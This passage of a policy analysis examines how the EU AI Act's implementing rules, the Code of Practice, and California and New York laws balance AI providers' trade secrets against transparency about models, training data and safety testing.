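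The industry groups disliked the power to disable logging of this access more than almost anything else in the draft. BSA argued that without logs a provider cannot check that officials and experts used their access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe saw a conflict with Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of systemic-risk models to maintain adequate cybersecurity. The March draft had referred to disabling "and removing" such logging, and the final text drops "and removing" but still allows logging to be disabled.

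Their concern seems justified. If a thief stole an expert's password while the logs were off, the provider might not notice, and the Commission would have a record only if its own system kept one. BSA suggested that both sides agree on a logging method. They could, for example, encrypt the log so that neither could read it alone until the evaluation ended. The Commission could accept this under the current text, because disabling a log that the provider cannot read would hardly be "necessary".

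### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It normally finds them through an open call, from which it may build a standing list, but it can also appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Article 92 expressly allows experts from the panel, so CCIA Europe's complaint that the Act does not give the panel this task is weak. The association's worry about impartiality is more reasonable, because a panel member who had helped to warn about a model could then be chosen to evaluate it.

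To judge an expert's independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts also have to declare their interests, which the draft did not require. Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk points out that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare their interests from the previous five years. Both agencies publish the declarations. The AI Act requires publication for members of the scientific panel, but the Implementing Regulation does not expressly require it for other experts. Uuk accepts that AI has far fewer qualified evaluators and proposes letting people move freely from industry until August 2028.

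Another addition to the draft lets providers submit reasoned observations about an expert. An observation is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria, so a suspicion that the expert is friendly with a rival will not be enough.

The same expert may evaluate several competing models, which CCIA Europe feared could leak trade secrets. The Commission has to take earlier appointments into account, but they do not disqualify anyone. Some overlap is probably unavoidable in such a small field. Even an expert who keeps quiet about how three companies train their models will still have that knowledge in their next job. Uuk wanted to stop experts from joining a provider for 12 months after an appointment, but the final text has no such rule. It has stricter rules for the outside lawyers and experts who read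 an enforcement file for a company under investigation. They have to tell the Commission if they go to work for that company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

### One contested document

Article 9 of the Implementing Regulation governs confidential documents in proceedings that may lead to a fine. Suppose the Commission suspects a provider in Dublin of inadequate safety testing and opens proceedings against it. The Munich company behind the Isar models volunteers a 40-page report on how it tests its models, as an example of good practice. The report includes Isar 2's test scores, its training compute, the fee paid to an outside testing firm, and a security weakness that has not yet been fixed.

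The Commission has to tell the Munich company that others may get access to the report. Because the company volunteered the report, the Regulation treats the company as having agreed to access under Article 8, which covers two groups. The Dublin provider's staff receive a redacted version if the Commission's preliminary findings mention the report. A few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can normally read the whole file without redactions, but they are not allowed to pass on what they learn.

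The Commission then sets a deadline for the Munich company to mark its secrets, and the company marks all four items. It may have to justify each confidentiality claim separately, supply a redacted version and describe each redacted passage in neutral words, such as "fee paid to a testing firm". If it does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as non-confidential.

Officials accept the confidentiality claims about the compute and the fee but reject the one about the test scores, because the company published those scores when it launched the model. The weakness is a real secret, but it is in software that both companies use, and the Dublin provider says the weakness explains the failure the Commission has accused the provider of. The Commission can disclose a real secret if there is an "overriding interest". According to the Regulation's preamble, officials have to weigh the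 harm to the company that supplied the document against the accused company's need to defend itself.

They decide that the Dublin provider needs the passage. The Munich company has one week to object to the disclosure of the scores and the weakness. If it objects, the Commission may adopt a reasoned decision setting a disclosure date, which must be at least a week after it notifies the company. During that time, the company can ask the General Court to suspend the decision, and the court's president can do so provisionally before hearing the Commission. If the Commission works quickly, the whole dispute could last little more than two weeks.

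CCIA Europe called the one-week period "particularly short" and asked for extensions where a company has many documents to handle, but the final text kept it. Article 13 allows extensions of time limits that the Commission sets, but the Regulation itself fixes this one-week period, so a company could not count on getting more time.

The Commission gives providers at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, though CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks. Providers still have no right to an oral hearing or an independent hearing officer, both of which BSA describes as standard in competition cases.

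Uuk, by contrast, objected that the draft protected providers and the parties to a case but did little to inform the public. He asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations, which the final Regulation does not require. The Regulation also does not expressly protect the identity of a company that complains about a provider. Such a company may rely on the provider's model for its business and fear losing access, but to keep its name secret it would have to claim that the name is confidential information.

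### Could this procedure settle disputes over the list?

The European Commission cannot apply Article 9 to the list, because the article covers only documents obtained for proceedings that the Commission has formally opened with a view to a fine. Notifications and routine documentation are excluded. Extending the Regulation would not work either, because it is based on two provisions of the AI Act about evaluations and fines. But the Commission could adopt similar steps as its normal practice when it prepares an entry.

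Most of these rules would also work for the public list. A provider would mark the fields it considers secret and give a reason for each, in line with the case law on confidentiality. The neutral description could be published as a note in place of a withheld figure. A reasoned decision with a delay before publication would give the provider time to go to court, as the *AKZO Chemie* judgment requires for business secrets. One week is also more reasonable for an entry with eight fields than for a file with thousands of pages.

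The exception for an overriding interest is a poor fit for the list, because in an enforcement case it protects a company that could be fined 3% of its turnover. Someone reading the list is not accused of anything, and Article 52(6) contains no such exception. The Commission would do better to ask only whether the information is really confidential.

I would also be a mistake to publish everything a provider failed to mark.

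### The general duty of secrecy

Outside enforcement cases, confidentiality depends mainly on Article 78 of the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, it binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act, including temporary contractors. They must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, explicitly including source code. The exceptions in the Trade Secrets Directive, such as the one for whistleblowers, still apply. Under Article 113 of the Act, Article 78 has applied since August 2025, not August 2026 as the page states, so it also covers what providers submitted between those dates.

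Authorities may request only data that are "strictly necessary" for their work. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need them. If officials delete a provider's compute figure after checking it for the list, they may have to ask for it again when the threshold changes.

Article 78 does not stop authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The Commission could presumably warn hospitals about a weakness in Isar 2 without publishing the report that revealed it. It can also share confidential information, which may include a provider's secrets, with regulators outside the EU if an agreement with them guarantees adequate confidentiality.

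Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU binds officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. It specifically mentions information about companies' business relations and costs. The Implementing Regulation extends the duty to outside experts.

The EU may have to pay damages if the Commission breaches confidentiality. In the 1970s Stanley Adams, an executive at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, gave the Commission evidence of the company's anticompetitive conduct. The company identified him with the help of documents the Commission had handed over, and the Swiss authorities arrested him. In *Adams v Commission* (145/83), the Court of Justice held in 1985 that the Commission had to compensate him for half of the damage he suffered, partly because it had failed to warn him of the danger. A provider whose secrets leaked could also sue, but it would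 have to prove what they were worth, and compensation would not restore their secrecy.

### The regulator as a target

Companies worry more about theft than about officials disclosing their secrets. BSA describes model weights as high-value targets for governments and organised crime, and cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND that listed 38 ways to attack them. BSA adds that other countries, some with weaker security or hostile intentions, could cite the EU's example to demand the same access.

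The AI Office will hold the same kind of files that hackers stole from the European Medicines Agency. In December 2020, the agency disclosed that hackers had broken into its systems and obtained documents it held to assess Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine. Some of the documents appeared online a few weeks later.

How much damage a theft would do depends on what the Commission stores. Stolen documentation would help a competitor understand a model, but a thief with the weights could run it at once. The weights are also easy to move. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it would take about four and a half hours:

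(2 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte) / 10^9 bits per second = 16,000 seconds

The rules offer some protection. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess the expert's security arrangements, and it may end the appointment if they later prove inadequate. The final text also applies Article 78's rules on cybersecurity and deletion to experts, which addresses CCIA Europe's complaint that the draft had no deletion rule. The Commission can require outside lawyers to read the most sensitive documents in enforcement files on its premises.

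The technical requirements are much less detailed, and a company cannot tell from the Implementing Regulation how well the Commission would protect its files. CCIA Europe asked for a cybersecurity clause based on the EU's data protection law, which names encryption and regular testing as examples of good security, but the Regulation has no such clause. It requires companies to send documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which shows who signed a document and whether anyone has changed it since, but does not hide its contents. The Commission may issue further specifications. It also chooses how live data from a model is transmitted, and may invite the provider to suggest another method.

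The simplest way to protect model weights is to keep them on the provider's own machines and have evaluators access them there. The European AI Office has organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which may be a step towards this arrangement if "embedded" means that evaluators work inside the company. Thieves could still attack the evaluators' connection, but the Commission would have no second copy for them to steal.

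## What must AI companies publish about training data and safety despite trade secrets?

Companies guard their training data and safety tests far more closely than the names of their models, but the EU, California and New York all require them to publish something about one or both. Drafters of these rules had to decide how much detail the public gets, a question Article 52(6) leaves open for the list.

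### The EU's summary of training content

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source providers, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. Under the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed" and should take account of trade secrets. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers all data used at any stage of training, whether or not anyone holds rights in the data, but not material that a model only looks up while answering a question.

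| Type of data | What the provider has to publish | What it can keep to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets compiled by others | Name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the rest | How much of each it used |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it has such licences, and for which media (text, images and so on) | Who the rightsholders are and what they were paid |
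| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | Names that are not public |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers and how they behave, the collection period, the kinds of site and the main domains | Smaller domains and individual pages |
| User data | Whether it used people's prompts or data from its other services, and a description of those services | Amounts and details |
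| Synthetic data | Names of the models on the market that generated them, and some information about other models | How it generated and selected them |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data used for training in its medium. A company that used 5 trillion tokens of public text would have to name every public text dataset larger than 150 billion tokens.

The most demanding field concerns crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy their pages. The provider has to list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took. A large company that scraped two million domains would list 200,000 of them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so a start-up that scraped two million would list only 1,000. The scope of this requirement caused confusion from the start, according to MLex's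 *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*. The natural reading is a tenth of the domains, but it could also mean the biggest sites that together supplied a tenth of the content, which might be only a few dozen.

Even a list of 200,000 domains would leave out the small website where a photographer in Porto shows her work. The Commission recommends that providers tell people like her, on request, whether they scraped a given domain, but answering is voluntary. A provider could also have got her pictures from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without ever visiting her site. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so the provider has to name the archive but need not list the domains in it.

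The Commission weighed trade secrets against openness when it wrote the template, so providers do not have to argue about each answer. It asked for specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights. Providers can keep the exact mix of sources and their methods for selecting data secret. They need to say little about licensed data because the rightsholders know about their own contracts. That is reasonable for a newspaper that licensed its archive, but a freelance journalist whose articles are in the archive may know nothing about the deal.

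The template has no general option to leave a required field blank because the answer is a trade secret. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 can leave gaps if they cannot find the information despite their best efforts, but they must say so and explain why.

### Too little or too much?

In March 2025, copyright holders said a draft of the Code of Practice "sets the bar so low" that it would give them no meaningful help, Fortune (2025) reported. That July, a coalition of European authors', musicians' and publishers' organisations called the template, the Code and the Commission's guidelines a missed opportunity to protect their rights.

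Campaigners for open data were disappointed too. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* says that the group had proposed its own blueprint for the template. The Commission adopted much of its structure, including the categories of data and the coverage of every training stage, but chose broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

AI developers pushed for less disclosure while the Commission was still drafting its requirements, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The software association BSA made a similar objection to California's law on training data. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that describing a dataset's contents and how a company processed them may reveal proprietary information. Goodwin adds that disclosure is also difficult in practice because developers often don't know where scraped material came from or who owns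 it.

The EU template addresses much of the trade secret objection because it does not require providers to disclose their data mix or filtering methods. The objection is stronger for the list of domains. A rival could compare 200,000 domain names with its own list and crawl the sites it had missed. It still wouldn't know which pages the provider had kept after filtering, and that information is probably more valuable.

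The rightsholders' complaint is hard to answer in the case of individual creators. The photographer in Porto cannot learn from the template, even if it is perfectly completed, whether a model was trained on her pictures. A large publisher gets more out of it, since its domain should at least appear on the list. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares data disclosure rules to nutrition labels and argues that the disclosure rules tend to fall short of their aims.

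### How many companies have published a summary?

Very few companies published training-data summaries at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any in March. Some companies had included a paragraph or two about training data in their other documentation. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future complained that major providers were not meeting even the template's reduced standard.

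The approach of enforcement evidently helped get summaries published. By 7 August, five days after the Commission could start imposing fines, researchers at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin had found 39. By early December, the tracker on the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 from 28 providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI.

The tracker also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none. The number of actual breaches may be lower, because several versions can share a summary and the researchers call their analysis preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but apparently none for GPT-5.6 Sol. If both came from the same base model and data, one summary could cover them, but it would have to name both.

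Although IBM and Writer disclosed their final training compute in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, they are also on the list of missing summaries. No summary was found for any of their models.

The researchers grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency (whether it is clear and complete) and for usefulness (whether people can act on it). They use 242 checks, 46 of them on scraped data. Of the 64 summaries they had graded by early December, only six got an A or A+ for transparency, all from small European developers or research projects. OpenAI's summaries got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's mostly got C and D+, and Google's got C+ and C. Microsoft's Phi-4 came last with D and F.

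The researchers want more disclosure and chose the checks themselves, so a different group might grade less severely. Small developers also find openness easier, especially if they train mainly on public data and have few secrets to protect. But some gaps are clear omissions however the summaries are graded. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Mistral and some others had not named their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block. Most providers mentioned Common Crawl but did not specify which of its regularly published editions they used.

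Some of the wording was also vague. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a stated date. The summaries were also very hard to find. The researchers came across several by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with the model's documentation.

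Some of this may have improved since August, when the researchers had seen half as many summaries. The Commission has been questioning companies about missing forms, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. No fine over a summary was publicly known by early December.

### Safety documents under the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not require providers to publish their safety tests, so public access depends on Measure 10.2 of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter. Signatories promise to publish summaries of the safety frameworks and model reports that they send the Commission in confidence. The summary of a model report must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms.

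The promise requires a company to publish only if, and as far as, publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. A company could argue that outsiders don't need the document for that, and the Code sets no deadline for settling the question. The promise also exempts "similarly safe or safer" models, which are, roughly, no riskier than a model that has already passed a full assessment.

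Signatories can leave things out of what they publish to keep safeguards effective, such as a prompt that still gets past a model's filters, or to protect "sensitive commercial information". That category is wider than trade secrets and would presumably cover an embarrassing comparison with a rival's model. The Code does not require companies to mark what they have removed, so someone who reads that a model "performed acceptably" in a test of cyberattack skills cannot tell whether the company cut a table of worrying scores.

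Officials can compare the public summary with the full report, which limits how misleading the summary can be, but readers have to trust that they do.

### California's law on training data

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data, covering 12 topics. The law covers systems released since 2022. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), it has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with public weights.

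| | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains | Sources of datasets, with no list of domains expressly required |
| Licensed data | Yes or no, and which media | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Size | Three broad ranges for each medium | Number of data points, for which ranges can be enough |
| Processing | Respect for copyright opt-outs, removal of illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |
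| Dates | Collection period for scraped data, and the latest date for all data | Collection period and first use in development |

The EU requires more disclosure about websites, while California's AB 2013 requires more about licensed data, including who owns a dataset, which can reveal a commercial deal. AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so a developer that wants to protect one has to argue that the "high-level" summary the law requires can leave it out, or go to court.

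xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court. It sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 and called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The next day it posted a short disclosure that, it said, revealed no trade secrets. It argued that the law really demanded much more.

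#### Is disclosure a taking?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. According to Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that developers invest heavily in finding high-quality data, and that the quality and uniqueness of the data give a model its competitive advantage. If the state makes a company publish a trade secret, it becomes worthless, and California offers no compensation.

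The argument has a respectable basis in US case law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned pesticide test data that Monsanto had given a federal agency, the US Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. It ruled that disclosure could be a taking if the company had submitted the data while the law promised to keep them confidential, but not if the law had already warned that the agency might publish them. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients, in order of quantity, so that the state could publish them.

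xAI can say that it had no warning about models it built before California passed AB 2013 in September 2024. The commentary on Mondaq considers this retroactive reach worth watching. On the other hand, no law had promised xAI secrecy, as one had promised Monsanto. A high-level summary is also much less exact than a list of ingredients in order. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, points out that general information is harder to claim as a trade secret.

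On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry generally and said little about itself. According to PPC Land (2026), the company conceded that many developers use overlapping datasets. It did not allege that its own datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

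xAI could presumably repair this by describing particular datasets to the judge under seal, so that the public would not see them. Its failure to do so in the first round may mean that it has no very distinctive secret, or only that its lawyers preferred to attack the whole law.

#### The free speech claim

xAI came closer with its claim that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help customers choose between products. Such rules face a moderately strict test, under which the state has to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but a company needs a likelihood of success to get a law suspended. He also thought it too early to decide whether terms such as "dataset" are too vague.

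xAI and California took their arguments to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. xAI now says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. California replies that xAI still hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief that the free speech organisation filed in July in favour of transparency.

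At the hearing on 18 November, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Winning this appeal would give xAI only temporary relief, because the constitutional questions would go back to Judge Bernal, who has paused the case. Meanwhile, the duty to publish continues.

#### What other developers' disclosures show

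OpenAI and Anthropic posted their California training-data summaries without suing. Mondaq's commentary takes this as a sign that companies can comply without exposing trade secrets, so xAI has to explain why its situation is different. That inference holds only if the posted summaries comply with the law. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into a few broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users, and says that collection began around 2018. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic's summary obviously fails to meet the spirit of the law. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI can comply with little risk to its secrets, but the public will learn little about the training data.

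xAI has also published EU summaries for Grok 4.5 and a voice model while it fights the California law. That makes it harder for the company to argue that any structured disclosure is ruinous. But the summaries got only C+ and C for transparency, so they don't show that a fully completed form would be harmless.

### SB 53 and redactions with reasons

California's other law, SB 53, deals with safety and has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. "Large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, have heavier duties.

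A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report gives the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. A company can include the report in the "system card" or "model card" that it would normally publish with a model. Large developers also have to publish a safety framework.

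The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) allows developers to redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe in the published version what kind of information is missing and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

If a developer removes the name of a password system from its account of how it protects a model's weights, the published page could read, "Name of a security product removed, because attackers could look for known weaknesses in it." A reader can judge whether that reason is plausible. If the developer removes three pages on biological weapons and gives only "public safety" as the reason, the reader still knows that three pages are missing and can ask the attorney general to investigate.

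One weakness is that the developer makes the first decision about what to redact, and no official approves it in advance. But the developer must publicly state its reason, and the unredacted original remains available as evidence if that reason turns out to be false.

Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists cannot request them. State officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but Goodwin (2025) notes that they must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents.

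### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. A company can presumably publish one set of documents for both states.

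New York also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details, and its owners if it is privately or closely held, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Large developers also share the department's costs. The AI Law Wiki lists a penalty of $1,000 a day for not filing, which is trivial for a business with more than $500 million in revenue.

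It is unclear whether this amounts to a public register, because the duty is to file with the department and filings are not automatically public. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a new office in the department will have power to write detailed rules, which might settle the question.

Even a public version would be of limited use as a template for the EU, because it would list developers rather than AI models. It would also name some owners, which the EU's list seems unlikely to do in any version.

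### What could carry over to the list

These laws use five techniques:

| Technique | Example | Who decides what to leave out | What readers learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | EU training-content summary | The Commission, in advance | Which details no provider has to give |
| Summary in the company's own words | Measure 10.2, AB 2013 | The company | Usually nothing |
| Redaction with reasons | SB 53 | The company, which has to justify it | What kind of detail is missing, and why |
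| Aggregation | California's yearly incident report | The authority | Totals only |
| Filing with an authority | RAISE Act disclosure statement | The legislature or the authority | Little, unless the authority publishes the filing |

The fixed template would transfer best to the list. The Commission could decide once which fields an entry has and how precise each one is, after consulting providers and the people who will use the list. Providers would then have much less to argue about each time they release a model. The worst problems with the training-content summaries arise because the company writes the text and has reasons to be vague. These problems should be smaller for the list, because the Commission would write it. The Commission has the providers' documents, so it wouldn't need to write that a model "may" exceed the threshold.

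SB 53's rule on redactions would suit the few fields that a provider has good reason to keep secret, such as training compute. The Commission would decide what to redact instead of the provider, but it could still require the provider to keep the unredacted original. EU officials must delete confidential data they no longer need, so it would be practical for the provider to store the exact figure and produce it again when the Commission reviews the entry.

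California allows redactions for security reasons, which Article 52(6) does not mention. To withhold a detail that would help attackers but has no commercial value, the Commission would have to rely on another provision, most obviously Article 78, which also protects public and national security interests.

Free-form summaries are poorly suited to facts that people need to work out their legal duties. Anyone who modifies a model has to know whether the original is in the systemic-risk category, and they can't learn that from a paragraph about the provider's commitment to safety. Summaries would be more useful for explaining why the Commission designated a model.

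Aggregation works badly with so few models. Suppose two new models join the list in one quarter, and the Commission publishes only their average training compute, 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider of one knows that its own model took 3 × 10^25. It can work out the other:

2 × (4 × 10^25) − 3 × 10^25 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP

With 40 models in the group, one provider could learn almost nothing about another from the average, but readers would also learn little about any particular model. Totals could help researchers judge whether the threshold still makes sense, but not someone looking up a specific model.

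Providers already notify the Commission. That is enough for an unreleased model, but it cannot replace publication for a model on sale.

People struggle to find the training-content summaries, so each entry on the list could easily include links to the model's summary and to any safety documents the provider has published. This would reveal nothing new, and a missing link would show that a document had not been published or that the Commission had not found it either.
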